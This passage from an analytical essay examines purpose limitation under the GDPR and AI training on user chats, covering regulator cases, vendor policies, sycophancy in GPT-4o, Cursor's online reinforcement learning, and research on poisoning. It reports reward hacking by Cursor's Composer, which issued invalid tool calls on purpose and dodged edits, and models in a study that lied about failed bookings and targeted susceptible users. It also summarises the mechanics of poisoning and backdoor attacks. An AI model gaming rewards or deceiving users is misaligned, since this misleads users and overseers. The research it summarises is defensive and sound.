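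The lack of a heading for purpose is only weak evidence, because the DPC can discuss purpose under other headings. For example, it told companies that explaining a use afterwards does not excuse a failure to explain it beforehand. The DPC classes this as transparency, but the purpose rule also requires companies to declare purposes in advance.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has promoted its approach as good for business as well as privacy. Its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) describes an "engagement driven strategy" that supports innovation by giving companies more legal certainty. The approach has advantages. The DPC got LinkedIn to cut its training data before any training took place, whereas the Garante spent years on a fine that a court then annulled.

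But private talks leave little that outsiders can check. The DPC describes selected changes in a few paragraphs, and the public cannot compare them with what the companies first proposed. A company that drops a plan may have accepted that the plan was unlawful, or may have decided that a dispute would cost more than the data were worth. Outsiders cannot tell whether X deleted every copy of its datasets, or whether the DPC raised purpose limitation with LinkedIn and then settled for less data. An undertaking also binds only the company that gives it, and competitors cannot learn from it what the law allows.

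### Why purpose seldom decides a case

Purpose limitation has played a small part in the main cases about training, at least in public.

| Case | Data | Grounds named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023–2026 | Training data, including users' chats | Legal basis, information for users | Opt-out form; fine annulled |
| X, Ireland, 2024 | Public posts | Fundamental rights | Training on the posts stopped, datasets deleted |
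| X, Ireland, since 2025 | Public posts | Lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency | Undecided at the end of 2025 |
| Meta, Ireland and Germany, 2024–2025 | Public posts | Mainly transparency and objection (DPC), legitimate interest (Cologne) | Training went ahead with more safeguards |
| LinkedIn, Ireland, 2025 | Members' data | Transparency, minimisation, special categories, minors | Less data, more filters |
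| Unnamed companies, Ireland, 2026 | Private messages | The GDPR, without an article | Plans dropped |

The same pattern appears outside AI training. In 2024 the DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million over behavioural analysis and targeted advertising, which are typical ways of reusing data for new purposes. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*, the reprimand concerned lawfulness, fairness, transparency and legal basis. These few cases support the hypothesis that authorities prefer those grounds, but the cases are neither a random sample nor independent, since the DPC handled most of them.

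Part of the reason for this pattern is that large developers now declare training as a purpose in their privacy notices, so the compatibility test does not apply to the chats they collect afterwards. An authority that objects must argue that the declaration was unclear or that the company had no legal basis. It can usually do this from documents, because the GDPR requires a company to tell people its purposes and its legal basis.

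Legal uncertainty is probably another reason. The results of the compatibility test are hard to predict, and the authorities have no common position on how it applies to training. In *Digi*, the Hungarian authority relied on purpose limitation, but the EU's Court of Justice was more sympathetic to the company on that point than on storage limitation. A regulator facing a well-funded appeal has good reason to rely on rules that are more likely to hold up in court.

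Authorities enforce the purpose rule when the facts are simple. In 2019 the Belgian authority fined a mayor €2,000 for sending election messages to people who had emailed him about a property matter. They had given him their addresses to discuss the property, and campaigning was clearly a different purpose. It is harder to say whether training a general model on users' questions is incompatible with the purpose of answering them, because the training may improve its later answers.

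Remedies may matter too. A company can add a notice, a form or a filter before launch and then go ahead. If an authority found that training was incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, a better notice would not be enough for data the company already held. If the company had already trained on that data, the authority would also have to decide what to do about the model, because engineers cannot easily remove the data from it.

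Purpose still influences many of these outcomes indirectly. An authority cannot judge whether data are necessary without asking what they are for, and a company's stated purpose affects what users can reasonably expect. When LinkedIn agreed to train on a smaller dataset covering a shorter period, it accepted a restriction on reuse, whichever principle the DPC had in mind. But enforcement on the usual grounds tends to produce better information for users and easier opt-outs, both of which leave the company free to choose a very broad purpose.

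The DPC went further when it objected to training on private messages, because it opposed the use itself. In contextual integrity terms, it protected the norms under which people write to each other, regardless of what the agent's provider had declared. If the DPC explained its reasoning in a formal decision, other authorities could consider whether that reasoning also applies to confidential conversations with a chatbot.

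### Deleting the model

No European authority in these cases is reported to have ordered a company to delete or retrain a model, although the European Data Protection Board accepts that authorities may order deletion where it is proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further, using its power to act against deceptive practices. It alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Amazon's 2023 settlement over its voice assistant Alexa was narrower. Amazon paid $25 million over allegations that it had kept children's voice recordings too long and undermined parents' deletion requests.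 It had to delete certain recordings and could not use them to improve its algorithms, but it did not have to destroy the models behind Alexa. The Everalbum order shows that a regulator without a general rule on purpose like the GDPR's can still make a company delete models developed with misused data, by holding the company to what it told its users. Such an order would be much harder to justify as proportionate for a general chatbot than for Everalbum's face recognition system, which was built for one product, because deleting the chatbot's shared weights would take the service away from everyone who uses it.

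## What happened in deployed systems that learn from users

Like Everalbum, the large chatbot developers make specific promises to their users, mostly about advertising, deletion and the sale of data. But they declare such broad purposes for training that it is hard to say what would violate them.

### What the developers declare

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may all train on a consumer's chats unless the user switches this off. The table gives the main terms from OpenAI's and Google's help pages and from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which announced the company's current rules in August 2025.

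| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that stops training on future chats | "Improve the model for everyone" | Model improvement | Keep Activity |
| Chats left out of training | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | 18 months by default, 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
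| Business accounts | No training by default | Separate commercial terms | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
| What the company may still use after an opt-out | Rated conversations | Rated conversations and those flagged for safety review | Rated conversations and anonymised data |

All three have exceptions to their retention periods. Google, for example, keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

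AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which restates what vendors' pages said on 2 December 2026, lists 15 of 27 AI tools as training on user data by default. It lists Microsoft Copilot as not doing so, although King and colleagues interpreted Microsoft's policies in 2025 to mean that it did.

In 2025, Anthropic began training on users' chats unless they disabled this, whereas it had previously done so only if they enabled it (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, and it did require existing users to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude. The new rule covers only new or resumed chats, so it mostly respects what people were told about their older ones. But Anthropic says the training data can include "the entire related conversation", so someone who reopens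 an old chat to change one sentence of a letter presumably brings the whole letter under the new rule.

Gemini users give up more when they refuse training. Google's Keep Activity setting controls both training and chat history, so users can't keep a record of past chats without allowing training. Turning the setting off also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace. Google states that no Gemini setting controls its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

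Meta's terms are harder to compare because they cover social media as well as chats. In the EU, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that Meta would train on people's exchanges with Meta AI as well as on public posts. Meta originally wrote that it did not train on private messages between friends and family. In March 2026 it clarified that it may do so if anyone in the conversation shares the messages with its AI features. One person can submit a friend's messages for training this way, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission later objected to something similar in the plans for AI agents.

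Meta changed its terms again in the autumn. In September, *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) described privacy as a centrepiece of the company's new products, including its assistant Muse. A month later, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reported new terms that let Meta scrape users' data for AI, and noted that people in the EU and UK could object to certain uses "for now".

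### Who reads the chats

Training on chats often involves people reading them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Some of their work trained the chatbot to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

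The reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). If the woman with epilepsy had left training on, a reviewer might have read her letter without her name but with a note about her illness and shifts. Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers. Anthropic told Cox's outlet that it does so for users who have the training setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first.

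OpenAI's help page lists improving model performance among the reasons staff and contractors may read chats, unless the user has opted out. The dispute is about whether users know this. Cox's outlet asked OpenAI where it had told them, and the company pointed to a help page only after the article appeared. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Under that judgment, a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them, so removing usernames does not excuse a missing notice.

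### How specific the purposes are

The companies state their purposes for training in these words:

- OpenAI may use consumers' content "to improve model performance".
- Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* promises to use data "solely to make Claude better for everyone".
- Google uses it to "provide, maintain, improve, and develop Google products, services, and machine learning technologies".
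- Meta's policy, in a copy kept by the tracking service ConductAtlas, includes developing AI "for Meta Products and for third parties".

All four resemble the phrases that the Article 29 Working Party usually considered too vague. One way to test a purpose is to look for training that it would exclude. OpenAI's wording excludes almost nothing, since a company rarely trains a model to make it perform worse. Meta's is broader still because it extends to other companies' products. Anthropic at least names one product, but "solely" is hard to reconcile with its terms for rated chats, which it may also use to "conduct research" and "study user behavior". Google gives the most detail in the part of its notice that explains its legal bases in Europe. Its examples there, such as learning which of its models is best suited to answer a particular question, illustrate the purpose without limiting it.

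The companies are much more precise about what they will not do. OpenAI does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. Anthropic promises not to use personal data from training to build profiles of people or market to them. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and says it will "clearly communicate" any change. A user can understand these limits, and a regulator could show that a company had breached one.

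But such limits last only as long as the company keeps them. Meta (2025) announced in October that it would use people's chats with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads they see, starting on 16 December in most regions. A chat about hiking could lead to ads for hiking boots. Meta declared this purpose to users several weeks before the new use began, but it is unclear from the announcement whether chats from before that date count. Meta excludes health and other sensitive topics when choosing ads, but the announcement includes no such exclusion for recommended posts. If the letter had gone to Meta AI, the woman should not see an ad for epilepsy medicine because of it, but the announcement doesn't rule out a suggested epilepsy group.

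### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft's Tay, the best-known failure of a chatbot that learned from users, is more an example of abuse than of the problems with broad purposes. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and misogynistic messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, explained in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that a group of users had coordinated an attack that exploited a vulnerability. Tay is a good warning about hostile users, but it is weak evidence about what training on their messages does to a model, because Microsoft did not publish the details of how Tay learned and some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated whatever a user dictated.

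Meta prepared for trolls when it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, in the United States in August 2022. Users could rate its messages and give a reason for a thumbs-down. Ju, Xu and colleagues compared ways to learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial and non-adversarial case* (2022). Some methods assessed each message separately, while others used all of a user's messages to detect bad behaviour. The user-level methods worked best, because a single odd rating could be a mistake but a troll usually leaves many.

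Another technique, Director, gave the model a second output that scored each possible next token as good or bad. The model learned these scores from labelled examples and combined them with its usual predictions when writing replies. Meta later trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from participating users. Xu, Ju and colleagues reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) that people preferred BlenderBot 3x to BlenderBot 3 and that its responses were safer in difficult conversations.

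User-level filtering works, but it creates a privacy problem because it requires a record of which messages came from the same person. Anthropic, by contrast, separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to service providers. A company could filter before it removes the link, or replace the name with a code, but it has to hold the linked data for at least some time. Security is a legitimate reason to hold that data, but it is a second purpose that the company should declare.

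### How ratings changed GPT-4o

Ratings can mislead training even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

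OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen:

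$$R = w_p\, r_p + w_u\, r_u$$

Here $r_p$ is the score from the primary signal, $r_u$ the score from user ratings, and $w_p$ and $w_u$ are their weights. Suppose a flattering answer scores $\Delta_u$ higher than a candid one on user ratings and $\Delta_p$ lower on the primary signal. Training then favours flattery whenever

$$w_u\, \Delta_u > w_p\, \Delta_p$$

Training never favors flattery if $w_u$ is zero, but if $w_u$ is large enough, even a slight preference among users for agreeable answers will make training favor them, and training repeats that preference over a huge number of examples. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

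OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update anyway. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, on which a model trained to earn approval will naturally do well.

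OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The explanation of the cause comes mainly from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effects of these changes from those of the ratings. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent one that reflected badly on its testing. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier weights. It undid everything the update had taught the model, good and bad,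 so a rollback would be a very crude way to remove one person's contribution.

### Cursor's loops

OpenAI released its main GPT-4o updates weeks or months apart. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs much faster learning loops. One of them trains Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

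Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion below that point. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

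Cursor adjusts the weights with a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of that action, and $R$ is the reward. $J$ is the average reward, which training is meant to increase. The formula applies to actions taken by the current model, so data from an older version become less useful after each update. Cursor therefore releases a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), collects responses to it and trains again. Each release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

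The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the gain came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a more confined approach, which GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used in 2022. A small separate model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those with low scores. A filter like that has little capacity to retain anyone's code. Cursor instead changed the main model because it already represents code in much greater detail, but that detail also makes it harder to limit what the model learns.

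The other loop trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, but a computer is easier to simulate than the person directing it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor uses real sessions instead:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and records how they respond.
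2. It collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code increased by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3 percent. The post gives no sample size or margin of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to judge. But those two measures track the user's work more closely than a thumbs-up does, because a programmer who keeps an edit has to keep working with that code.

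Composer nevertheless learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call (a command to read a file or run a program). Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a task it was likely to fail by issuing an invalid call, and training taught it to do so deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

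In the other, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to return to editing, and its editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. The same incentive is useful in Tab, where a reward of zero for doing nothing teaches the model to stay silent when it is unsure, but Composer's users had asked it to do the work.

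Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to detect than simulations do, because people trying to finish a task notice when the model cheats. They add that the reward must capture what users want. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o shows why this matters, since users seemed to like the faulty version.

### Failures within a declared purpose

A purpose limit would not have prevented either failure. OpenAI had told users that it trained on their content to improve its models, and it added the ratings for that reason. Cursor likewise states that it uses interactions to improve Composer. Both companies used the data for the purpose they had announced, but they chose rewards that measured improvement badly.

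This is more a limit of the rule than an objection to it, since purpose limitation was never meant to guarantee good engineering. A more specific purpose might still have helped. If OpenAI had declared that it would use ratings "to find and correct inaccurate or unhelpful answers", an update that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger would have conflicted with that purpose. The company would also have had a reason to give thumbs-down ratings more weight than thumbs-up ratings, since it says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The purpose "to improve model performance" gives no such guidance, because performance had improved by OpenAI's own measures.

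A declared purpose also doesn't settle how quickly a model may change. A user who agreed to help improve Composer could use several versions of it in one day. Frequent releases let Cursor correct a mistake within hours, but its automatic tests have only minutes or hours to find one. OpenAI missed sycophancy even after a slower review that included expert testers.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check the wording of a policy. Open Terms Archive records changes to companies' terms, including Anthropic's new default, and its *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* documents Meta's change. These records prevent a company from quietly rewriting its past promises, but they don't show what it does with the data.

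Even a simple setting is hard to verify. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, describes an online discussion in September in which users reported that ChatGPT's training setting had switched back on after app updates or changes of plan. Several users in the EU said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. The reports are anecdotal, and some users may have misremembered or changed a different setting. A dated log of each user's setting would resolve most cases, but OpenAI would have to provide it. The public learned the scale of human review of ChatGPT conversations from leaked documents, but leaks are not a reliable way to check.

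Two disputes in 2026 made the question more urgent for researchers, who may lose credit for a discovery if a model's developer benefits from their unpublished work.

#### Buckmaster and OpenAI

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the subject with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report the two positions:

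- Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work.
- OpenAI denies seeing the work. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

Buckmaster's reported accusation is that people at OpenAI heard about an idea, which would not require training on prompts. OpenAI's reply covers both hearing about the idea and training on prompts. The part about prompts is plausible if OpenAI finished training the model before Buckmaster wrote them, but two months is long enough in principle for prompts to reach a model, since Cursor trains its model on users' responses within hours. The claim therefore depends on when OpenAI ran its training and which data it used.

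#### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said that Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disagreed about the credit:

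- Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.
- Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

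Anthropic's statement about training needs explaining, because its consumer terms let it train on chats with the user's permission. Anthropic may have meant the Copenhagen transcripts, the particular model that ran the search, or all user transcripts up to that point. An auditor would need different records to test each claim.

#### Evidence that could settle such a dispute

A similar result doesn't establish copying, since two groups can reach the same idea independently, especially if both start from the same published work. Neither does a company's denial rule it out. Several kinds of evidence would be more useful:

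- Training records could show which chats entered which model and when, along with the researchers' account type and settings at the time. They would address whether the prompts influenced the weights.
- Access logs could show whether any employee or contractor opened the transcripts. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content, so it should have such records.
- The instructions given to the agents, with their full working, could show whether a person supplied the key idea. This evidence bears most directly on Mestre's suspicion, and on Buckmaster's.
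- An independent team could repeat the search with a version of the model trained before the researchers shared their work. If it found the same result without hints, the model did not need their data. A failure would mean less, because searches by many agents involve chance.

Testing the finished model for traces of the transcripts would probably help least. The model can learn a mathematical method from them as a slight tendency to try one approach before another, without reproducing any sentence that a researcher could recognise.

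The companies hold nearly all of the useful evidence, and they have good reasons not to publish it, including other users' privacy. An independent auditor could examine it in confidence, but would have to trust that the records were complete. A company could reduce the need for that trust by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each training set when training begins. If a dispute arose, the auditor could confirm that the company had not altered the set since then and search it for the disputed chats. The fingerprint would not prove that the company had trained on that set and nothing else, and it could not record what an employee had heard from a colleague.

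## Experiments with manipulated user data

Outsiders can rarely tell whether particular chats changed a commercial model, but researchers can plant chats and measure the effect. Most such experiments study poisoning. They give some idea of how much one user can change a shared model and whether a purpose limit would help.

### What a user controls and what an insider controls

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning, which changes only the training data, from model poisoning, which changes the training procedure. A corrupt employee might manage either. A chatbot user can manage only a restricted form of data poisoning. Suppose each training example has the form

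$$(x, y, f)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $f$ the rating. The user chooses $x$ and $f$, but the model writes $y$. An insider who can edit the training set chooses all three. A user who wants the chatbot to repeat a falsehood therefore has to get the model to say it once before rewarding it.

A successful attack also leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, because a general decline in performance would alert the provider. Fendley and colleagues call this "clean performance". They use "persistence" to mean an attack's ability to survive later changes, such as further training on clean data.

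### Planting falsehoods with ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested how much a user can manipulate a model using only prompts and ratings. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. 200 were poisoned, and the rest came from a public feedback dataset. The attacks had three targets: "facts" about invented animals, false financial news such as a sudden crash in share prices, and code that skips a security check when it connects to a website.

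The main experiments used a preference-tuning method called KTO, which learns from single ratings and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)]\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and $r_\theta$ measures how much more probable the answer has become than in the original model. The term $z_0$ accounts for how far the model has moved overall, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more probable and downvoted ones less probable, regardless of whether they are true.

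Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker an insider's access and wrote the false answers directly into the training set. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93 percent of open answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. Preference tuning can evidently change what a model asserts as well as its tone, and a provider that checked only general ability would miss the change.

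Acting as an ordinary user, Hillel and colleagues prompted a model to choose between a sound answer and a poisoned one, then upvoted the poisoned answers and downvoted the sound ones. The attack works best when the model gives each answer about half the time, because the user cannot reward a poisoned answer that never appears, and training has little left to change if it always appears.

| Target | Poisoned option chosen in multiple choice | Open answers |
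|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51 or 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect with up to 5,000 training examples |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No lasting effect with up to 5,000 training examples |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for invented animals comes from prompts that also contained the question the attacker expected other people to ask. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16 percent of open answers.

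These results are much weaker than the insider's. A multiple-choice test shows the model the falsehood and forces a choice, but most people ask open questions, and the model usually answered those with what it already knew. Insecure code is the exception, because although the multiple-choice figure of 53 percent is close to guessing between two options, 60 percent of the programs the model wrote freely were insecure, which is a serious result. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between two habits it already has is easier than teaching it something that contradicts its knowledge.

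The training method matters too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the same attack produced the falsehood in 11 percent of multiple-choice trials and 5 percent of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11 percent is far below the 51 percent found with KTO. The experiments also did not imitate commercial developers' possible use of filtered feedback or additional reward signals.

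### How many bad examples an attack needs

The percentage of feedback that is poisoned may be a poor guide to its effect. No single user supplies a tenth of a large chatbot's feedback, but when Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the weights the same way, while clean feedback on other subjects pushes in unrelated directions and doesn't cancel their effect.

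The best evidence that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters comes from pre-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. To create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, they used poisoned documents that each contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

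The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

If 250 items were also enough to poison a chatbot trained on a billion rated conversations, the share would be smaller still:

$$\frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000025\%$$

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents may not carry over to user ratings, although one determined person could submit that many ratings in a few days. Their attacker wrote every word of the poisoned documents, as an insider would, and used a trigger phrase that did not appear in clean text, so nothing in the training data contradicted the backdoor. A false claim about epilepsy medicine would have to compete with everything the model had read on the subject and with other users' ratings. The model also learns from every token of a document, whereas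 a rating is one positive or negative judgement, which a reward model may average with many others.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training after pre-training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as the model continued training on clean data.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a loop in which a model learns from users. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For the Llama model, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, the attacker wrote the answers used for training rather than just rating them. A provider would be wise to assume that a small, fixed number of bad ratings could do damage, but nobody has shown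 that the number is 250.

### Irrelevant messages and hostile ones

Some training methods are little affected by useless feedback. The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, described earlier, compares the probability of each token with and without the user's next message. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, the two probabilities are nearly the same, and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange. Training on randomly chosen conversations, not filtered for useful feedback, still raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 49.3 to 50.7.

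A hostile message is different because it is relevant. If the model correctly says that an office closes at five and the user replies "No, it closes at noon", the method treats the reply like an honest correction.

Models also learn quickly with this method. In one simulation, after only 50 interactions, a model's answers suited a particular user better than the original model's in over 85 percent of comparisons. When a simulated user reversed their preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Fast learning is useful in an adapter that serves one person, but it would help an attacker if many users shared the same weights.

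### Learning to manipulate susceptible users

Training on user feedback can cause harm even when no one is attacking the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-tuned model, on ratings from simulated users who reacted only to what they saw. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

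In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Only 2 percent of them were susceptible, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging what they were tempted to do. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why a model would learn to target people. Suppose a harmful answer earns $a$ more reward than a good one from a susceptible user and $b$ less from anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful answers pay only when

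$$0.02\,a > 0.98\,b, \quad\text{that is, when } a > 49\,b$$

If the model can tell susceptible users from the rest, harming the susceptible 2 percent increases its reward whenever $a$ is above zero. In the experiment, the model could read a short description of each user's character. Williams and colleagues found that the model also targeted susceptible users when the description did not call them gullible.

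The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even as 75 percent of the training data, only slightly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on some safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the changes.

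The study used only simulated users, who may have been easier to exploit than real people. GPT-4o's sycophantic update makes the general concern plausible, but it isn't evidence that a deployed model has singled out vulnerable people.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. They measured how much more a model exploited susceptible users than others, and correlated this with its size:

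| Setting | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General chatbot asked about trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

In experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, larger models exploited users less when acting as therapists but more when acting as general assistants. Telling the general assistant that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy only when the researchers also removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit reason for caution, but also better at noticing when a user's tone invites approval. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked did not predict which models would become exploitative.

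The training method reinforced only answers that the model itself had produced, which gave some protection because safety-trained models seldom produce harmful answers. Two models without safety training became much more exploitative in the therapy setting. The protection would probably be weaker against the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, who chose prompts that often led the model to give the unwanted answer.

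### Poisoned memories

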